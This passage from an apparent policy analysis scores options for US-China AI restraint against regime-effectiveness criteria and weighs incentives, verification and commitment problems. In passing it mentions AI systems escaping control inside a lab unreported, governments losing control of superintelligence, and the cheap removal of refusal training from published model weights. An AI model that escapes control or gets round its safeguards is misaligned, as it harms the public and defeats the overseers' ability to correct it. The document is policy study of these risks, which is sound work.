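Incongruity is low because a warning often helps the country that gives it. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power grid by mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, points out that two governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. Calling Beijing first would score a 1, because it makes retaliation less likely, which benefits Washington even if China never gives a warning in return. A detailed account of what went wrong would score closer to a 2, because it may expose a company's weaknesses and show how advanced its private models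 are, while much of the benefit goes to rivals.

The asymmetry is moderate (2–3). Most of the leading labs are American, so the United States would have more to disclose, but either country could be the victim. The cleavages are also moderate. The two governments oppose each other on chips and military power, but they had other issues to bargain over at the same summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists a longer tariff truce and Chinese purchases of American coal among the results.

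The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. This uncertainty is fairly easy to reduce (2–3), since officials could write a list. Observability has the widest range in the column. If an AI system damages somebody else's network, the victim will probably notice. But if it escapes control inside its own lab, the company can keep quiet, and the other government cannot tell whether a year without reported incidents had none or had some that were concealed.

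No powerful laggard stands in the way (1–2), though companies hold most of the information and may be reluctant to share it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the two leaders met. So the line shows that Washington and Beijing can cooperate when neither has to give up much, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit that hurt their interests.

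### Safeguards against misuse

Both governments have also said they want to keep dangerous AI away from third parties. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said future talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, Quartz reported. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of their talks reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Tsinghua CISS gives the clearest reason for cooperating: AI may let small groups, or even individuals, do biological harm that once required a state laboratory, and neither country gains from that.

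A strict rule would burden China more than the United States, and without that difference the problem would be benign. The burden is greater because China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights, while most leading American companies sell access. A company that sells access can refuse a request or close an account, but users can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are published. Beijing also benefits diplomatically from free models, which Roytburg describes it as using to court the rest of the world. This makes China a little like the upstream state on a river, except that the harm from its models could also reach China. Asymmetry therefore scores 3–4, while incongruity stays at 2–3. Incongruity would be 2 for a rule covering only the few models that could help someone make a weapon, and 3 for a rule against publishing frontier weights at all.

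American officials have begun to cite the misuse of AI as a reason to compete. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American technological lead is the best defence. A Chinese official could reply that a ban on open weights would benefit American companies by removing their cheapest competitors, and both could be right. Interests do not divide entirely along national lines, however, because many American businesses use Chinese open models and would also lose from a ban (2–3).

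Uncertainty also scores 2–3. Governments understand the general danger, but it is much harder to measure how much a given model adds to what an attacker could already do. Observability is better than for the other three forms, because anyone can download an open model, or pay for access to a closed one, and try to get past its safeguards. That would justify a score of 1 for public models, but the score rises to 3 for stolen weights and for special versions that a company supplies only to chosen customers.

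The pushers are strong but not dominant (2–3). The United States wants safeguards and is home to the best models, but it cannot decide for Moonshot or Z.ai whether to publish. One company's refusal could put a dangerous ability into circulation, so the last company to agree has a lot of power over the result.

### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but hadn't tried to define it. Bessent gave the most concrete account of the agreement the next day, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed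 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work.

Neither country wants a machine to start a war between them, so their interests largely converge on whether AI may launch a major operation, for an incongruity of 2. Once a war has begun, a force that lets AI choose targets may act faster than one that waits for an officer's approval. Each side would be tempted to drop the approval step, which is closer to a 3. Bessent ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions", so it is unclear how strict the rule is for these smaller decisions. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. It recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept, partly through unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers.

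Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect some asymmetry (2–3). Automated launch decisions might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground, and the Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has more use for a weapon that can retaliate without them. China might fear this more than the United States does, because it has far fewer warheads. The cleavages score 3–4 because the two armed forces also plan against each other in nearly every other respect. The main reason not to score them a 4 is a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which ABC News also reports.

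The uncertainty (2–3) is mostly about what "involved" means. It could mean that a general spends an hour weighing the options, or that a lieutenant has ten seconds to approve what the system recommends. Rendall and his co-authors warn that people may come to rely too much on an AI's judgement during a crisis, in which case a human would be present but not really in control.

Checking any of this is very hard (3–4). Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show who or what made a decision inside a command post. Investigators might be able to work it out from records after a war, but governments want to know beforehand.

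The power score is low (1–2) because both leaders back the idea, though they may have given up little by doing so. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and several nations had already given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. If neither military would have let AI launch a major operation anyway, Downs and his co-authors would call that part of the promise shallow. It could still be useful later if AI becomes good enough that generals want to delegate more, because a government would then have to break a public promise to do so.

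### Limits on training

Unusually, the call for limits came from within the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

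Trump, by contrast, has resisted international limits on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On the eve of the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

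Xi's language is warmer. In People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he says the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. But calling for cooperation falls short of offering to train smaller models, and it is easy for the side that is behind. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Since the American government treats AI as a race to win, and a large Chinese company has set out to build superintelligence, an incongruity of 3–4 seems right. Public statements are an imperfect guide, however. Officials were discussing guardrails in private while Trump rejected them in public, and two months later he accepted some, at least in name.

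The asymmetry (3–4) comes from the American lead. Any starting date would favour one side, because a halt tomorrow would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, while a rule that let China catch up first would end the American advantage. The cleavages are just as bad, because several of the countries' other disputes concern the same lead. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. An American proposal to limit training could easily look like another export control to Beijing. The score might be 3 instead of 4 because the two governments can still bargain over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths.

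Limits on training are also the least understood of the four forms (3–4). Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Negotiators would have to decide which abilities are dangerous before anyone has built the systems that have them. Even a successful halt might not remove the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system that is already ahead of safety research stays risky during a pause until the research catches up.

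Observability depends on what the treaty limits. A cap on the number of chips in large data centres might score a 2, since buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. A cap on what a model can do would score a 4, because companies keep their newest models private and a rival could only guess what those models can do.

The score for power (3–4) needs explaining, because some of the pushers run the companies that would have to slow down and so, in Underdal's terms, have power over the activity. The ozone talks began with far less help from the industry. But none of these companies can bind a competitor, and not every company supports restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow rival countries. Only governments can bind everyone, and the American government is currently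 a laggard. American voters may be less keen on racing. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though people who agree with that in a poll may not care much about it when they vote.

### Two opposed codings

The scores for limits on training are based on what governments have said so far. Governments might come to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage and keep control of the system, or that whoever builds it would lose control, with disastrous results for everyone, including the builder. These two beliefs would probably lead to very different scores.

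| Feature | Both governments expect a decisive advantage | Both governments expect loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | 4 | 1–2 |
| Asymmetry | 4 | 2–3 |
| Cumulative cleavages | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Uncertainty | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Observability | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Power of pushers and laggards | 4 | 1–2 |

Incongruity is 4 if the winner takes everything, because breaking the agreement is then worth almost any sacrifice and the problem is close to a pure contest. It falls to 1 or 2 if the winner also loses control of the AI, because a country then gains little by cheating. The score is 1 if each government would stop even on its own, and 2 if each would stop only when it trusted the other to do the same.

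The asymmetry score falls less. A halt matters more to the country that is behind if it would stay behind for good, but that difference matters much less if both countries are mainly trying to survive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, though, the laggard may still gamble on an unsafe system when the danger is high enough to persuade the leader to pause, so the score does not drop to 1. The power score falls as far as the incongruity score because governments that feared losing control would change sides. Both would become pushers and could compel any company that disagreed.

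The other three scores do not change. Someone certain that superintelligence would be uncontrollable still doesn't know which training run would produce it. Their certainty would not make it easier to see what happens inside a data centre or settle the dispute over chips. However, the same observability score has different consequences in the two columns. In the first, one hidden violation might decide the contest, so a 4 could be enough to make a treaty fail. In the second, a hidden violation is even more dangerous, but few people would want to commit one.

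The two readers differ about as much as limits on training and incident reports do in the main table. Governments' beliefs about control may therefore matter as much as the kind of restraint they negotiate. The main coding is closer to the first reader because American policy is. This is not evidence that the first reader is right about the technology, since the scores measure what governments want, not what would happen to them.

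### How do these profiles compare with the regimes that worked?

The Oslo-Seattle index adds asymmetry and cleavages only when incongruity, its rating of the problem itself, is 3 or 4. They therefore don't affect the score for incident reports, but they are added in full to the score for limits on training. Misuse safeguards and military control are close to this threshold, so small changes in what governments propose could change their scores sharply. With simple addition, each would total 2 if its incongruity were 2, and between 8 and 10 if it were 3. The jump is partly an artefact of the index, but the drafting of a proposal would matter even without it. A rule that AI may not start a major operation poses a different problem from a rule that AI may not pick targets, even though both come under human control.

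Incident reporting looks most like the regimes that succeeded, since interests mostly converge and nobody powerful is opposed, but it lacks an institution. The two governments have agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel, and ABC News calls the Chinese statement one page long and light on details. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, Breitmeier and colleagues found that the level of joint control over functions such as monitoring had an average partial correlation of 0.46 with behavioural change and 0.39 with problem-solving. A communication channel ranks near the bottom on joint control. These correlations may overstate the effect of joint control, because governments that already want to cooperate are also more willing to set up joint bodies.

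Reports could also matter because they can improve knowledge. Of the regime features that Breitmeier and his co-authors tested on the Oslo-Seattle cases, contributing to better knowledge had the strongest link with behavioural change, at 0.59. Its link with problem-solving was much weaker, at 0.27. In the larger database, the figures were 0.28 for compliance and 0.22 for problem change. If American and Chinese officials used incidents to build a shared understanding of how AI systems fail, they might reduce the current uncertainty about limits on training. A channel used only in emergencies would reduce it much less, and the officials have not yet said which kind they intend.

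Military control is less promising than the core Oslo-Seattle variables alone suggest. Those variables are fairly favourable, with moderate malignancy, moderate uncertainty and support from both presidents. But the parties mostly can't see what the others do, a problem that Underdal's idea of malignancy leaves out. Tanker owners complied reliably only once the rule required equipment that inspectors could see, the separate ballast tank, and it is hard to think of a military equivalent.

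Misuse safeguards are a more mixed case. Outsiders can test compliance, and both governments have an interest in the result, but one side bears most of the burden. The same was true of the Rhine and fur seal agreements, and in both cases the countries that wanted restraint compensated those that had to change.

Limits on training resemble the cases that went worst. The problem is malign and poorly understood, a combination described as "lethal" in the Oslo-Seattle study. The regimes that solved malign problems had good knowledge, strong institutions and powerful pushers, the parties that press for an agreement. At present governments do not agree on where the danger starts and have no joint institution, and the pushers are heads of companies rather than of governments. If both governments came to fear losing control of AI, the pushers would gain power and the problem would no longer be strongly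 malign, but the gaps in knowledge and institutions would remain.

None of these profiles comes with a probability. The Oslo-Seattle odds describe a few dozen cases, mostly about fish, pollution and wildlife, and another coder might change the scores here by a point, so attaching those odds to them would be false precision.

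## What could make restraint in frontier AI easier to sustain?

The ozone and fur seal treaties lasted because governments changed what each party would gain by complying. Researchers have proposed similar changes for AI: substitutes for the most dangerous systems, payments to states that hold back, and penalties for states that don't. Better monitoring could also help, by making it harder to profit from cheating. But rivals in AI are mainly competing for a lead over everyone else, which only one of them can have.

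### Can anything replace a frontier system?

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs once another gas kept food cold. Frontier AI is harder to give up because one model has so many uses. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the cures and economic growth it hopes AI will bring. By contrast, they argue, a country that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or health care.

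Narrower systems could reduce the sacrifice that restraint requires. William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued in January 2026 that international AI projects should limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill isn't sure this is technically possible. One obstacle is that an AI doing AI research spends much of its time writing and testing code, which customers also pay for. Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to find and remove them. Even a model without these abilities could speed up ordinary science, which might then produce new weapons.

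Nothing can substitute for a lead itself, because a lead is worth having only if others lack it. But a government that wants a lead mainly because it fears domination by a rival might accept better defences instead, while one that wants to dominate would not. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of weapons with built-in limits on attacking. If both sides had working shields, neither would need a lead to be safe. The idea is still speculative, and each side would have to believe that the other could not remove the limits.

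Methods for controlling AI are easier to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about control. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could support restraint, since faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a method that only made racing less dangerous would remove part of the reason to hold back.

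### What could the leaders offer?

Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. Recent proposals rely mostly on sharing resources and access.

The technical governance team at MIRI, an American research institute, proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence and would offer computing power as an incentive to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies jointly buy a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. In the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments follow a recommended course called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two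 countries first pause training and later resume it under rules that make companies publish their algorithms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends computing aid for poorer countries without requiring restraint in return.

| Proposal | Offer | Recipients | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Supervised computing power, technical help, cheaper monitoring | Treaty members, especially poorer ones | Wealthier members |
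| Belfield | Access to a jointly trained model | Members of an American-led partnership | The partnership |
| Plan A | Published algorithms and access to models | Other companies and countries | Frontier companies, which give up secrets |
| Goldstein and Salib | A joint lab's models and half the computing power to run them | The United States and China | Both governments |
| *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* | Computing power | Institutions in poorer countries | Development banks and donors |

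Most of these offers would go to countries without a frontier lab, which have the least to give up. China would be harder to persuade. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by offering it algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that the US government is likely to refuse those terms. But the Chinese government would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

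The concession could be large. If Parrack's nine-to-one ratio also holds for the chips that run finished models, sharing computing power equally would reduce the American share of the two countries' total from 90 to 50 percent.

In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for giving the American government 15 percent of the revenue, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). The deal did nothing to reward Chinese restraint, but it does suggest that chip controls are negotiable.

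### Does shutting out rivals help?

MIRI would also penalise countries that stay outside its treaty. Members would refuse to sell them advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and would ban imports of their AI services so that companies there could not win customers by neglecting safety. The export ban is plausible because few companies supply the key parts and equipment. Besides the Taiwanese and Dutch companies that make chips and chipmaking machines, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips also wear out, so outsiders' stocks would shrink.

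This could work well against a third country if the United States and China both joined. But while a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade limits by meeting the treaty's standards, China cannot get American chips by agreeing to limit training. The chip controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to restrain itself.

Export controls may also speed up the growth of a rival chip supply. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes China as rapidly improving its own AI chips and expanding its cloud services abroad. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years before the broad American controls of 2022. But if China overcame Huawei's large shortfall and built a complete supply chain of its own,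 there would be much less to offer it or withhold from it in an agreement.

MIRI proposes escalating responses to states that keep developing superintelligence anyway, from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally seizing or disabling hardware. The last steps might stop a small state, but against a nuclear power they could start a war.

### How well can states check on each other?

Payments and penalties both depend on knowing who complied. According to Patell and Guest, a government checking limits on training would need to verify that its rival's known AI systems lack the forbidden abilities and that the rival has no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems may require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the rival's country.

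*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on verification techniques that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. These techniques include chip meters that record how much computing is done, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to check a company's work without exposing its secrets. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of chip-based controls could take several more years to develop. They also note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a model that passes inspection may not stay safe.

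IFP, an American think tank, wants a consortium of industry and CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, to test verification tools on real hardware and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. That would be a useful trial, but it would not help find hidden data centres.

Plan A starts with a simpler check. During the pause, inspectors would only need to confirm that data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the aim is a "trustless" deal, one that neither side could break even if it wanted to. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do. Under the plan's caps, the computing power with strict privacy for consumers could be only a millionth of the amount without it. One of the plan's authors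 replies that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

Checks on computing power also become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough, and no inspectorate could monitor every group of 100 chips. The halving rate is invented, but Rendall and his co-authors expect the same problem in the long run. MIRI proposes letting a technical body lower the treaty's thresholds immediately, for 30 days unless the members' council objects.

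Governments can share evidence of danger without waiting for better hardware. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. The work is slow, but agreed terms would be some progress, since Trump and Xi have yet to define superintelligence.

### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

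The strongest objection to side payments would remain even with perfect monitoring. Once a state has decisive power, it no longer needs the other side's cooperation, so it has little reason to keep paying. James Fearon set out this commitment problem in 1995 and Robert Powell developed it in 2006, both to explain why states fight wars that leave everyone worse off. Urpelainen describes it as a case where an acceptable agreement exists but one party will eventually break it.

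Suppose AI will bring two countries benefits worth 20 a year for five years, or 100 in all. If they race, the laggard expects 40 in total and the leader 30, and the race wastes the other 30. The leader could instead give the laggard 45 over the five years to hold back and keep 55, which would leave both better off. But suppose that holding back lets the leader pull decisively ahead after one year. From then on, the laggard could get only 5 in total by resisting, so the leader would have no reason to give it more. The most the leader can credibly offer is all 20 of the first year's benefits plus 5 later, or 25. The laggard expects 40 from racing, so it races.

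A halt on both sides avoids this problem while it lasts, but each would worry about who would pull ahead when it ended.

Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of showing good faith work badly here. A state could spend heavily on a gesture of restraint, but a state that planned to dominate its rivals would spend as much to keep them from attacking first. A public promise is also weak, because foreign disapproval matters little to a state that no longer depends on anyone. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office before the time comes to keep its promise.

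They also argue that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States will get there first, or that it would use such power to destroy other states. If the rival sees an even chance of each, it puts the chance that all three are true at one in eight, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking. That reassurance might need to last only until the rival catches up.

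Fearon doubts that superintelligence could overcome nuclear forces, as he explains in an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If he is right, nuclear weapons could also make restraint easier to sustain. In the example, if they let the laggard hold out for 25 instead of 5 after the first year, the leader could credibly offer 45, and the deal would work.

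### Joint control

Goldstein and Salib accept that a bare promise to share models would not be credible, since a country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. They propose that the United States and China merge two of their best labs into one and fund it so well that it stays ahead of every other lab. Each country would get its own version of every model, so neither would have to rely on the other to share.

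This works only while the joint lab is the best in the world, and each government would still have to make sure the other wasn't hiding a better one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* warns that an international project could be more bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors, and that more parties could make secrets harder to protect. An equal share of the models is also of little use to a country that can't keep its share of the chips.

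### Small steps

Powell's argument depends on how fast power shifts. In the example, the laggard's value from racing falls by 35 in one year, from 40 to 5, and the leader has only 20 that year to compensate for the loss. If the value fell by 8 a year instead, the leader could give the laggard slightly more than 8 each year and still keep most of the benefits. The laggard could go back to racing at every step if the transfers stopped.

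The American chip deals with Gulf states have some of this structure. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that the deals will take several years to carry out and that Washington could withdraw or limit export licences if a partner broke the terms. MIRI's treaty would likewise begin with transparency and add commitments gradually. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the balance could shift within months, before governments could complete any exchange.

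### Mutual vulnerability

A state could also give others a way to punish it if it breaks a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids a weakness of ordinary deposits, which a state could wait to get back before breaking its word. But a state with powerful AI might take the chips by force, or have so many others that losing these would do it little harm.

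In Plan A, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take over the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy the centres first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises several objections. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. The country whose economy relied less on AI might also gain by triggering the destruction. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear signal because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous. China may also see no need for such a deal, since it leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that falling some months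 behind in AI would be fatal.

The author who replied concedes that this last possibility would significantly weaken the case for China's interest in a deal, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one.
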